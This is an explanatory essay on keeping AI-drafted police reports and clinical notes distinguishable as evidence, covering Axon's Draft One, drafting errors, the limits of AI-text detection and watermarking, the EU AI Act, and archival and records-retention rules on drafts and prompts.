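# Keeping AI-written text distinguishable in records that may become evidence

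## What happens to a record when software drafts it?

A record is a document that someone makes or receives in the course of an activity and keeps as evidence of it. A police report records a stop or an arrest, a clinical note records a medical visit, and an invoice records a sale. Nobody looks at most records again, but a few are needed years later, when a prosecutor, a patient's lawyer or an auditor has to find out what happened and people argue over single words.

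Until recently, the words in a record usually came from the person who signed it, or from a clerk or colleague whom a court could question. AI systems now write many of them. Some US police departments use programs that draft a report from an officer's body camera audio, and some doctors use "ambient scribes", which record a consultation and draft the note of it. The main attraction is saving time. In KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), the police chief of Heber City, Utah, says a report that once took an hour now takes about 10 minutes. But *SB 524* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill on such reports, cites the only randomised trial at that date, which found no measurable time saving.

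When software drafts a record, the finished document has at least two sources, and a few terms help to keep them apart. A machine draft is the text an AI system produces before any person edits it. The signer is the person who approves the final record and takes responsibility for it. Provenance is where text came from, including who or what made it, from what sources, and by what steps. Provenance can differ from one phrase to the next, so it can be stated separately for each span, a continuous stretch of text such as a sentence or phrase. An audit trail is a time-ordered account of who or what created, changed, viewed or approved a record.

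### One street stop, from camera to file

In an invented case, an officer stops a man on the street while her body camera runs, and says aloud, "he's reaching for his waist". Drafting software then produces a ten-sentence report that includes "The man reached into his waistband." She keeps that sentence and five others unchanged, edits two, deletes two and types two of her own, so the report she signs also has ten. Her spoken words describe a movement towards the waist, but the drafted sentence puts the man's hand inside his clothing, where people carry guns. That difference might matter a good deal to a judge deciding whether she had grounds to search him.

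Products differ, but Axon, a US company that sells body cameras and a drafting program called Draft One, has described the program's steps in enough detail for us to follow the stop through them.

The camera records picture and sound, and uploads the sound when the officer stops recording. Axon's product manager, Noah Spitzer-Williams, explains in Police Magazine's *Axon's Report Generator* (2024) that the program works from the audio alone (some competitors use video too). The draft therefore leaves out whatever the officer saw and did not mention. To compensate, Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) advises officers to narrate aloud, to repeat what people tell them, and to translate aloud when someone speaks another language. This gives the program more to work with, but it can also replace other people's words with the officer's. A witness's statement in Vietnamese enters the draft as the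 officer's English version, and the original survives only on the recording.

Speech-recognition software then converts the sound into a transcript. In the invented stop it gets the officer's remark right, but real street audio is harder. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of them Axon staff, acknowledge in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* that when people talk over one another, the transcript can assign part of one person's speech to somebody else. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) tested Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, on body-camera footage. It did well on routine traffic stops, but in chaotic scenes it repeated phrases and missed important details. The same study compared two sizes of Whisper by counting the words that appeared in only one of the two transcripts, and the smaller version generally produced the longer, more detailed text. Because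 a transcript depends on the program that made it, running the recording through a newer program later may produce a different text from the one used for the draft, so the original transcript needs to be saved if anyone is to see what the draft was based on.

Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four experimental AI pipelines on 27 public recordings from British police cameras. The best overall attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker, and 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the footage. Police have never used the pipeline, and the recordings lean towards severe incidents and edited news clips, so these are not error rates for products in service. But they suggest that identifying the speaker is a weak point with this kind of audio, which matters because police reports depend heavily on who said what.

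The officer then chooses an incident type, a charge level and a length, from about 200 to 800 words. If her department allows it, she can also type or dictate extra details, which Axon tells officers to treat as an informal memo. The program works these details into the narrative but keeps no copy of them, and the audit trail shows only that she supplied some. The program sends the transcript and her notes to a large language model, which generates text by predicting likely continuations. It also sends what Spitzer-Williams calls "a set of instructions" for turning a transcript into a police narrative. Axon writes those instructions, and the finished report doesn't include them.

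By this point, a sentence in the draft might come from the recording, the officer's notes or, when she works inside Axon's own records system, fields she has already filled in elsewhere on the form. It might also have no source at all. Axon's guide lists what the audit trail captures about a drafting request: the user, her IP address, the recordings, the incident type and charge level, whether she made an arrest, and whether she added narration. The list doesn't include the instructions or the model version, so a later investigator could not rerun the step with any confidence.

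The model now writes its ten sentences, by default in the first person as the officer. If the transcript lacks something, such as a description of the man, the model leaves a bracketed gap for her to fill. Spitzer-Williams says Axon has turned the model's "creativity" down to zero to keep it to the facts in the audio. That setting presumably makes the model choose the most likely wording. It does not check the wording against the recording, and "reached into his waistband" may be more common in police reports than "reaching for his waist". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group that investigated Draft One in 2025, raises a similar worry about the word "yeah". A man may say it only to show that he is listening, and a draft may turn it into agreement or even a confession.

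She then edits the draft, cutting it from twelve sentences to ten. Eight of the ten began with the model and two with her, but even that count is rough. If the model wrote "He refused to give his name" and she changed "refused to" to "did not", the model wrote the beginning and end of the sentence and she wrote the middle, so spans are a more useful unit than sentences here. The report doesn't show that two sentences were deleted. She may have removed them because they were wrong, irrelevant or helpful to the man, and the report would look the same in each case.

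The software also does not preserve the editing stage by default. When a department uses another company's records system, the text in Axon's editing window exists only in a browser tab and is lost when the tab closes. Draft One can keep the original draft, but that setting is initially off, and the software never saves the edited versions in between. Capturing the changes is fairly easy technically. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes an optional programme in which a language model compares the machine draft with the submitted report and summarises what the officer changed, to help Axon improve its product.

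Finally, the officer types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits, and believes it matches her recollection. The statement covers all ten sentences alike. A signer may also be unable to check the audio, because by default a newly created user role in Axon's system can read transcripts and generate drafts without permission to play the recording.

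Departments that use another company's records system copy and paste the text into it. This step removes more information than any other, because it transfers the words without anything that linked a sentence to a moment in the transcript. Officers can copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the program asks for a signature. Afterwards, Axon's log shows that the officer requested a draft from a particular recording and signed for it, but the police file doesn't show which sentences the software wrote. Sometimes a department cannot even identify which reports the software drafted. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list reports made with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, which requires a disclosure line in each report, found more than 3,000 with a keyword search.

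### A frog and some pine needles

The best-known error of this kind also happened in Heber City. In FOX 13's *Ribbit ribbit!*, Sergeant Rick Keel explains that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background while a body camera recorded. The drafting software, which FOX 13 identifies as Draft One, included the film in its narrative and wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* covered the story in January 2026 and dated the report to the previous month.

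The California committee quotes an Oklahoma City detective who had defended these programs on the ground that "everything the AI-generated report says was heard". That was more or less true of the frog report, since the film's dialogue was on the recording. But the software turned lines from a television into events at the scene. With the transcript, someone could work out whether the speech recogniser had already attributed the film's lines to a person in the room, or whether the language model had failed to separate them.

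The story's origin is unclear. According to the Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), Heber City's chief told the city council in late October 2025, before his department's own trial began in November, about a report in which an officer turned into a frog and a magic book granted wishes. He had heard it from his son-in-law, who works for the police in West Jordan, also in Utah, and the film was something like *Harry Potter*. Perhaps two departments had the same mishap, or perhaps one story changed as people repeated it. The West Jordan text may also have been planted deliberately, since Draft One has a setting that inserts absurd sentences to make sure officers read the draft (one of Axon's examples involves a spy network of squirrels). Heber City had the setting off, and the Park Record does not mention whether West Jordan used Draft One or had the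 setting on. Neither outlet printed the draft, and the Park Record reports that Draft One did not retain originals, so the draft that would settle the matter is probably gone.

Dr Brent Sugimoto, a family physician, described the second error at a California legislative hearing in May 2025, according to a transcript published by the news organisation CalMatters. A patient with HIV had complained that clearing up pine needles scratched his arms, and the software's record of the visit mentioned intravenous drug use. The only explanation Sugimoto could think of was that the program had connected "needles" with "HIV", since injecting drugs is a risk factor for the virus.

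Sugimoto offers that explanation as a guess. Two months later, the California committee retold the case in its analysis and presented the guess as the established cause. The guess is probably right, but nobody outside the software company could confirm it without the recording, the transcript, and whatever else the model received about the patient, such as his diagnosis.

Sugimoto caught the mistake because he remembered the conversation and is interested in the technology, and he doubted that all his colleagues would have caught it. Any reader would notice the frog, but a note of drug use in the file of a man with HIV looks ordinary and could affect how the next doctor treats him. The blog essay *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (SmarterArticles, 2026) makes the same point about police work, contrasting a suspect who reached toward his waistband with one who reached into it, a pair of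 phrases close to those in the street stop. It also argues that a language model describes an ambiguous moment with the likelier phrasing and writes its guesses as fluently as everything else. The essay cites no measurement of how often that happens, though Sugimoto's note fits the description.

### Four questions about the same page

Arguments about AI-drafted records tend to run four questions together. Different evidence answers each of them.

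Suppose a language model working from a transcript writes "The man reached into his waistband", and an officer leaves the sentence unchanged. Proving that the model wrote it would require the machine draft as well as the final text, because the final text doesn't show who wrote each sentence.

A record is authentic if it is what it is said to be. If the page in court is the report that this officer filed about this stop, it is authentic, and it would still be authentic if the model had written all ten sentences. Testimony from a records clerk might be enough to show this.

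A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered since a stated moment, so whether the report has changed depends on the moment chosen. The report may not have changed at all since it was signed, but between the machine draft and the signature, two sentences were removed, two were added and two were rewritten. A records system that locks documents on arrival protects the signed version from later changes, but it can't show what changed between the draft and the signature.

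Neither the software nor the signature can establish whether the report is right about where the man's hand went. The video might, or a second witness, or the man himself. A court may also ask about reliability, the degree to which it can trust a record, or the process that made it, to state facts correctly. Reliability helps the court judge how far to rely on the report when nothing better is available, but a generally reliable process can still get the sentence about the man's hand wrong.

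Whether a record is authentic, who wrote it and whether it is accurate are separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others. If FOX 13 has the story right, the frog draft was authentic but false. The officer may be mistaken in the sentence she typed herself, while the five software-drafted sentences she left alone may be accurate.

Knowing whether the officer or the model wrote a word helps a lawyer check whether it is true. If the officer typed "into", the lawyer would ask what she saw, but if the model wrote it, the lawyer would play the recording, where the word is "for". David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told the Park Record that an officer who drafts with AI could end up testifying to the software's observations instead of her own. If she is asked on the stand whether the hand went into the waistband, she may well reread her report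 and say yes.

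## Can machine-written text be identified afterwards?

Some tests for machine-written text do well on long, unedited passages. But they work only from the final words, and the same words can be produced in different ways. The officer in the invented street stop might have typed "The man reached into his waistband" herself. A test also cannot recover the two sentences she deleted. If a police department keeps only the signed version and not the machine draft, a lawyer who doubts a sentence years later cannot rely on a test to show whether a model wrote it.

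Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, compares the problem with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges written messages with an unseen respondent and tries to work out whether it is a person or a machine. Turing's questioner can follow up a strange answer, but someone testing a finished document has to infer from fixed text how it was produced.

### How far apart human and machine writing are

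Some detectors measure perplexity, which is roughly how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Models tend to produce likely words, so low perplexity suggests machine writing. Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Both kinds give higher scores to text that looks more machine-made, and the user flags everything above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more machine text but also flags more text that people wrote.

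Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged, as the threshold for flagging a text changes. AUROC is also the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

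The best AUROC a detector can achieve depends on how much human and machine writing overlap. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much they differ. It is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the gap between the probability that a person writes the text and the probability that the model does. Suppose only two phrases were possible, and officers wrote "reached into" 40% of the time and "reached for" 60% of the time, while a model did the reverse. Each gap would be 0.2, so TV would be 0.2. TV is 0 when the two sources are identical and 1 when they never produce the same text.

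Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector obeys this limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even the best possible detector would rank the machine text above the human one in at most 68% of pairs. By a related formula from Schnell, the lowest possible error rate when both kinds of text are equally common is (1 − TV)/2, which is 40% here. A better algorithm can't beat these limits, because the text doesn't contain the information it would need.

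Nobody knows the true TV for real prose because there are too many possible texts to count. The limit also applies to the whole sample the detector receives, so more text can raise it. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, points out that as the number of samples from each source grows, the TV between the two collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. Three hundred reports by one officer might therefore show fairly convincingly that she uses drafting software even if no single report does, though they would not show whether the model chose the word "into" in one of them.

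Police and clinical records may also be harder to classify than the texts on which researchers test detectors, because they use standard phrases and the drafting software aims to imitate them. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, notes that people in earlier experiments wrote freely, with no required sections or length. Detectors can badly misclassify human writing that is plain and predictable. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them on average, but only 11.6% after ChatGPT had enriched the vocabulary, so machine help made the essays look more human. Those detectors are old, and Schnell also cites Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for one standardised essay exam and reported near-perfect results with no bias against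 non-native writers. A department might manage something similar for its own reports, but it would need many reports whose origin it already knew.

### What a flag means when most reports are human

Suppose a department files 1,000 reports, 100 of them machine-drafted. A detector catches 90% of the machine-drafted reports and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. It flags 90 + 45 = 135 reports, and a third of them are false alarms. It also misses 10 machine-drafted reports.

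A detector that catches 90% of machine text and wrongly flags 5% of human text is a good one. The difference between these rates can never exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of machine and human text, so this detector requires a TV of at least 0.85. If 500 of 1,000 reports were machine-drafted, it would flag 450 correctly and 25 wrongly, so only about one flag in 19 would be a false alarm.

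A court can't interpret a detector's flag without some idea of how common machine drafting was in the police department at the time. Police in Lafayette could not have supplied that figure because they had no way to list their Draft One reports. A detector's percentage doesn't solve this. Schnell explains that "98% AI-generated" might be the share of sentences that look machine-made, a rank within some reference collection, or a raw score that the developer has rescaled.

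### When a person and a model share the page

The arithmetic so far assumes that each report has one author. A signed report usually has two, the machine and the officer, which makes the meaning of "machine-written" unclear. If the officer rewrote half of every sentence, the term could describe the first draft, most of the words, or the choice of which facts to include.

The more a model has edited a human draft, the harder it is to tell that draft from wholly machine-written text. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) took 936 human drafts, had a model edit each one to different degrees, and tested how well a new detector could tell them from wholly machine-written text. The detector's AUROC was 93.5% on the unedited drafts and 77.7% when the model had changed 60–80% of a draft. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the texts that began as human drafts, the detector caught 79% of the machine-written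 texts in the first case and 52% in the second.

In the street stop the order is reversed, and the officer edits what the model has written. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* reviews earlier work on this, including a study of about 6,500 texts by Artemova and colleagues, in which expert human editing made machine text harder to detect. In an experiment by Baumler and colleagues with 81 participants, editing pulled the text towards the writer's own style, but it remained closer to the model's style than to what the same person wrote unaided. Ordinary human editing can also mislead detectors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) examined 135,389 pairs of documents from before and after professional academic editing, and the same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'.

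A detector that marks individual words would come closer to what a lawyer needs. In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained one by aligning human texts with their machine-edited versions and labelling each word as kept, substituted or inserted. Once trained, the detector needs only the finished text. It distinguishes edited from unedited words with an AUROC of 0.885, which means that, given a random edited word and a random unedited one, it rates the unedited word as more likely to be edited about one time in nine. Deleted words get no label because they have no position in the final text.

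### Putting a mark in the words

A provider can make detection easier by marking the text as the model writes it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In a common kind of text watermark, the provider's software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The division changes at every step, so readers don't notice the mark. Anyone with the key can recreate the divisions and count the green tokens, which make up about half of unmarked text and a larger share of marked text.

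Because the signal is in the choice of words, it survives copying and pasting, the step at which Draft One's text loses its link to the transcript. But the signal depends on the model having more than one possible next token. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) gives the formula for a simple version of SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google has tested on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot. When two tokens are equally likely, the chosen token carries the mark 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When only one token is possible, there is no signal. If Axon's zero "creativity" setting means always taking the most likely token, a watermark of this type would leave no signal.

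Editing a small share of a text's tokens can remove much of the signal that a detector relies on. In the design that Delbianco and colleagues simulated, the test for each token depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one token can remove the signal at that position and the next four. If an editor replaces 10% of tokens at random, about 59% of positions (0.9⁵) keep their signal, and the detector needs nearly three times as much text to reach the same confidence.

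The researchers set their detector to wrongly find the watermark in about 1% of unmarked texts. With 10% of tokens replaced, it recognised 24% of marked documents at 200 tokens and 90% at 3,200 tokens. It rated most of the short documents it missed as inconclusive. At 1,600 tokens, recognition fell from 88% with no editing to 3% with 40% of tokens replaced. If the rates for short texts held for the department's 1,000 reports, the detector would correctly flag about 24 of the 100 machine-drafted reports, miss 76, and wrongly flag 9 others. Draft One's narratives run from about 200 to 800 words, so many are short enough for detection to be weak.

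The simulation used artificial text and scattered substitutions. An officer who rewrites two whole sentences would damage the watermark less than someone who changes the same number of words across the page, because the positions spoiled by neighbouring changes overlap. But a detector also needs tuning for edited text. When Delbianco and colleagues tuned theirs on unedited output and then replaced 15% of the tokens, it missed the watermark in 80% to nearly 100% of marked documents.

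A watermark can also carry a date. In *TimeMark*, Che, Du and Gao (2026) change the secret key at short intervals, perhaps every minute, and keep old keys in tamper-resistant hardware under outside supervision so that the provider can't backdate a text. They recovered the right time for all 800 marked texts and found no time in the 800 unmarked ones, but the test checked only five candidate times per text. Their estimated chance of a false match is about 1 in 21 million for each wrong key, which implies a 2.5% chance of a false match in a search through every minute of a year. The method also needs at least 945 tokens, roughly 700 English words, and assumes that nobody has edited the text. It could therefore date a saved machine draft, but probably not the signed report, which an officer may have edited.

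Watermarks might eventually carry evidence of how a model reached its output. In *Towards Computational Provenance*, Belay (2026) built two tiny models that do arithmetic and made their wording depend on an internal state. A detector identified the state in all 128 test pairs for each model, but nobody has shown this in a model that could draft a report.

### The European marking rule

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

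A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission has accepted as an adequate way to comply, requires signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Delbianco and colleagues point out that this rule sets when text must be marked but doesn't guarantee that anyone can detect the mark later. For images, the code combines watermarks with signed metadata, but plain text has no file around it that would reliably keep metadata.

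The marking duty doesn't apply when a system only assists with standard editing, or doesn't substantially change the input or its meaning. That would cover a program that corrects the grammar of a doctor's own note, but presumably not one that writes the note from a recording. The duty also doesn't apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting criminal offences. A police drafting program might qualify, depending on the national law that authorises it, so the records most likely to reach a criminal court may be unmarked. The Commission also describes a narrow exemption for some business-to-business uses, which vendors of clinical software may try to rely on.

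Article 50(4) separately requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, which include law enforcement. Text that a person has properly reviewed is exempt, but a spell-check doesn't count as review. An AI-generated police press release that nobody had reviewed would need a label, but an ordinary incident report would not, because the police don't write it for publication.

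### Using a test result in a dispute

A detector's flag has some value as evidence. In the example of the 1,000 reports, a flag is 18 times as likely on a machine-drafted report as on a human one (90% against 5%), so it raises the odds that a report is machine-drafted from 1:9 to 2:1. That is too weak to settle whether a machine drafted the report, but it is a good reason to ask the department for its drafting logs. A party should also have to disclose every test it ran, because if ten independent detectors each wrongly flag 5% of human texts, at least one will flag a given human text about 40% of the time.

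A watermark result can be stronger, particularly for a long, lightly edited text. If an officer testified that she wrote a report unaided, and a detector with a known error rate of 1% found a particular provider's mark in it, she would find the result hard to explain. The EU code asks signatories to issue digitally signed detection results, which would help an expert show exactly what was tested. It also lets providers restrict access to unreliable text detectors, so a defence expert may first have to prove a legitimate need. A negative result would not help either side much, because the text might come from another company's model or an unmarked one, or the officer's edits might have erased the signal.

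If the officer admits using the software and disputes only the word "into", neither test will help much, and the lawyer will still need the machine draft and the recording.

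## What do archivists mean by provenance?

What the police department kept and how it filed it determine whether the machine draft and the recording still exist when a lawyer asks for them. Archivists worked on that problem long before drafting software existed. They also use the word provenance, but usually about a whole body of records, to mean the person or organisation whose activities produced it.

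A fonds is everything that a person or organisation made or received in the course of its work and set aside for later use. Under the principle of *respect des fonds*, an archive keeps each fonds together and doesn't mix it with others. An archivist who collected stop reports from forty police departments and filed them all under "street stops" would break this rule, and readers would no longer see which department's habits and software shaped each report. Under a second principle, original order, archivists keep the arrangement that the creator gave the records. *The Archival Paradigm*, a report from CLIR, a US library organisation, traces these ideas to French and Prussian archives. Three Dutch archivists combined them in a manual in 1898, and an international congress in Brussels adopted provenance as the profession's basic rule in 1910.

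The same thinking applies to single documents. A case number might connect the street-stop report to the video, the dispatch log and the arrest form, and the report means less without them. Luciana Duranti, an archival theorist at the University of British Columbia, calls these relationships the archival bond. InterPARES Trust, one phase of a research project she directs on trustworthy electronic records, quotes her 1997 definition in its terminology database. Under that definition, the bond arises when someone sets a document aside with the others from the same activity, and until then the document is not a record. When the officer pastes her report into another company's system, the case number can still connect it to the arrest, but not to the machine draft.

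### Drafts, originals and copies

Diplomatics, the study of how single documents come into being, began with efforts to detect forgeries. Duranti (1989) recounts in *Diplomatics* that the Jesuit scholar Daniel van Papenbroeck published rules for judging old parchments in 1675 and wrongly condemned a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I as a forgery. His mistake cast doubt on a whole class of royal charters, most of which belonged to one Benedictine monastery. The Benedictine Jean Mabillon answered in 1681 with a treatise comparing about two hundred documents by their ink, script, wording, seals and other features.

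People in the ancient world accepted a document as authentic because it came from a temple or public archive, so forgers deposited forgeries there. A locked records system has a similar weakness, since it protects whatever someone puts into it.

In diplomatics, a draft is a provisional text prepared for correction. An original is the first complete version that can have the effect its author intended. A photocopy reproduces a document's look as well as its words, while a simple copy transcribes only the words.

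Pasting the street-stop report into another records system produces a simple copy, but that copy may also be the original. If only the version in the department's own system counts as the official report, that version is the original because it is the first to have any effect, and the text in Axon's window was a final draft. The officer's statement that she reviewed the report in detail would then be attached to a draft, unless she signs again.

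Duranti holds that a draft preserves "the creative moment in the documentation process" and is of the greatest importance for working out what the people behind a document intended. A draft has no legal force of its own, although a judge may accept a proven draft when the original has disappeared or never existed.

In *Diplomatics*, a later article in the same series, Duranti (1991) argues that an electronic document comes into existence when its maker first saves it, because information that nobody has fixed to a medium is not a document. Draft One doesn't save the machine's text by default, so on this view the machine's ten sentences never become a document unless the department turns on the setting that keeps the original draft.

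A machine draft could also be a record in its own right. InterPARES requires a record to have a fixed form, stable content, an archival bond and an identifiable context. The record must also take part in an action and involve an author, a writer and an addressee, though one person can fill several of those roles. A machine draft that the department saves and files with the other records of the stop could meet all of these conditions. An unsaved draft would not, because it lacks a fixed form. Whether the draft is a record therefore depends on a software setting that the department controls.

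### Who wrote the report?

InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) defines the people involved in a record. The author is the person who has the authority to issue it, or in whose name someone else issues it. The writer has the authority and capacity to articulate its content. The originator is whoever holds the electronic address from which the record was made or sent, and the addressee is the person it is meant for.

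In the street stop, the author is probably the police department. Duranti's third *Diplomatics* article, from 1990, gives a parallel in which a mayor is the writer of documents that the city authors. The officer is the writer, and also the originator if she files under her own login. The addressee might be her supervisor or the prosecutor. Each role belongs to a human being or a legal entity, so the model can't fill any of them.

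Duranti had already rejected an early version of this argument, in which some archivists suggested that the designers of electronic systems share authorship of the records those systems help to create. She replied that WordPerfect is not the author of a letter she writes in it, and that a spreadsheet that calculates the tax on a sale is only following a procedure that people chose. Software is an instrument, but archivists still need to know how it works as part of understanding the procedure for making the record.

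The spreadsheet comparison is weaker for a language model. A formula determines the tax, and anyone can recalculate it, but nobody at Axon decided that the man's hand went into his waistband. Duranti's second point does apply to a language model. A secretary who composes a letter for her employer is not its writer either, unless he has delegated that authority to her. The writer is the person who was competent and responsible, whoever chose the words. An archivist can therefore correctly list the officer as the writer of all ten sentences, but that won't show the lawyer where the word "into" came from.

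### How a record is made and how it is kept

In *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), Duranti says a record's reliability depends on how complete its form is, for instance whether it has a date and a signature, and on how tightly rules controlled its creation. Its authenticity depends on how people transmitted and kept it afterwards, though courts have their own tests for authenticity. Keeping a record well can't make it more reliable. In Duranti's example, someone writes an electronic message without any set form or procedure, then seals or time-stamps it. The seal may make the message authentic, but no more reliable. She complained that organisations were investing in seals and time stamps while producing "the sloppiest records creation ever in the history of record making".

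Duranti holds that records are more reliable when the rules for making them are more rigorous and the routine is more established. An AI-drafted police report meets this standard surprisingly well because the software follows the same steps every time, but those steps don't control which words the model generates.

Her account does contain the missing condition, which is that the record must also come from somebody competent to make it, with a duty or a direct interest in making it accurate. The officer meets that condition for the two sentences she typed, but for the six she left unchanged, she meets it only to the extent that she checked them. The controlled procedure therefore has to include that checking rather than leave it to her conscience.

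InterPARES requires an authentic electronic record to have a clear identity and demonstrable integrity. Its identity is clear when the names of the people involved, the matter, the dates, the attachments and the archival bond are explicit and firmly linked to the record. To demonstrate its integrity, an archive needs to know which office handled the record, which office is responsible for the official version, what annotations people added and what technical changes it went through. InterPARES also expects the organisation to control who can create, alter or destroy records, and to keep an audit trail of what each person did to them. The more of these requirements an organisation meets, the stronger the presumption that its records are authentic. In the project's case studies, many systems failed to capture the archival bond at all.

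InterPARES allows a record to keep its integrity even if some of its bits change. An email, for example, can lose its original layout as long as its message and essential elements survive. A hash, the short fingerprint that changes if anything in a file does, is a stricter test. It can't distinguish a new font from a change of "for" to "into", though an archivist would treat only the second as damage.

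InterPARES defines annotations as additions made to a record after it is complete, so a department could meet every requirement on the list without documenting the changes the officer made before she signed.

### Paradata

Some archival researchers have proposed calling the missing information paradata. *Tracking the Functions of AI as Paradata & Pursuing Archival Accountability*, written by Davet, Hamidzadeh and colleagues on behalf of InterPARES Trust AI, the project's current phase, defines paradata as information about the procedures and tools used to create or process a document, and about the people who carried out the procedures. For the street-stop report, metadata would include who signed it and when, while paradata would include the model version, the instructions Axon sent with the transcript, the settings, and the officer's part in the process.

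*Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) starts with archivists who use AI tools on records already in their collections, for example to describe them, and who need to account for what the tools did. But the definition also covers creating documents, so it extends to a police report.

InterPARES Trust AI began in 2021 and runs until 2026. In the keynote lecture *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, Duranti (2025) gave its aims as finding AI tools that help with records, weighing their benefits and risks, and bringing archival principles into AI development. Its findings on paradata are still fairly general. Cameron, Franks and colleagues conclude that paradata comes both from the people who design and run an AI system and from the system itself. They also find that identifying which documents are enough to show that an organisation used AI accountably can be difficult,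 and that archivists will need new technical skills and vocabulary to do so.

In the street stop, the system logs the officer's request, and her department can obtain that log. The instructions and any test results come from Axon's staff, so a department that wants those would have to ask for both in its contract, preferably before a court needs them.

### Which drafts and prompts must agencies keep?

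On 21 August 2026 the US National Archives sent federal agencies its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the Act, a federal record is information that an agency makes or receives while doing public business and preserves, or should preserve, as evidence of its activities or for its informational value. Using AI does not by itself create a record, so the National Archives tells agencies to look at what happens to the material afterwards, such as whether officials rely on it in a decision, circulate it or put it into an agency system.

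A prompt is therefore likely to be a record if staff save it in an agency system and then circulate it or use it officially. An answer that an employee reads and never uses probably isn't one. An agency can log everything its staff do with an AI system without the log becoming a record until someone extracts part of it, for example for an investigation.

Suppose a federal agent had made the street stop. Her machine draft might be an uncirculated preliminary draft, which is usually not a record, and the agency could delete it at any time. Or it might be a record, because she used it for official business inside an agency system. It would then probably count as "intermediary", meaning she used it to create a later record, and the agency could destroy it once the later record existed. Either way, records law would probably let the agency delete the draft on the day she signed.

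The memo doesn't cover the duty to preserve evidence for litigation, which might require agencies to keep more. Agencies can also choose to keep more. The National Archives gives the example of requiring staff who answer freedom-of-information requests to save their search prompts in each case file, as evidence of how they searched. A law-enforcement agency could adopt a similar rule for reports, and would have good reason to, since one stated aim of retention policies is to protect the legal rights of people affected by the government.

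Ramzanali and Mullins argue in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (2026) that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their dealings with AI. The criticism has force because many of the tests depend on whether the agency captured the material. The Act covers material that an agency ought to preserve as well as material it has preserved, but the agency itself first decides what it ought to preserve.

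Australia's rules lean further towards keeping drafts. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, updated in June 2025 according to RIMPA, an Australian association for records managers, treats AI-generated content that federal agencies create or receive as official records from the outset. Staff may still destroy minor drafts and most prompts. But an AI output may be a "major draft", which the agency should keep, if it contributes significantly to a high-risk record or is a good draft that needed little further work. If a police report could support a prosecution and six of its ten sentences are unchanged from the AI draft, that draft seems to fit both descriptions.

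If an Australian agency decides it needs the prompts as evidence but can't keep them, it is supposed to consider whether AI is appropriate for the task. The guidance also calls for a label in the metadata, but only when an agency accepts AI text as final without human review, so the officer's signature would remove the need for a label.

City police forces in the United States follow state law, so none of this binds them. In North Carolina, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*, retention rules apply to AI-generated records and prompts, and officials generally can't destroy a public record unless an approved schedule allows it. This rule protects a draft only for as long as the schedule requires, so two departments that both treat machine drafts as public records could keep them for very different periods.

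### If the author is unclear and the document is never finished

Most of these ideas assume an identifiable author and a finished document. They fit a royal charter, which a king's officials issued in a set form, better than the street-stop report, whose words come from a model, an officer and whoever wrote Axon's instructions. Cameron and colleagues themselves describe AI as an unfamiliar, non-human agency that pushes existing archival practice to its limits and requires new concepts.

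In 1991, Duranti responded to a similar worry among archivists about "virtual" and "dynamic" documents. She thought the new names made the change look bigger than it was. In her view, a virtual document is like any first draft, and it becomes an ordinary record once its maker sends it to somebody in complete form. This works for the signed report, which is fixed enough to quote, but it doesn't help much with the draft, where most of the uncertainty about authorship arises.

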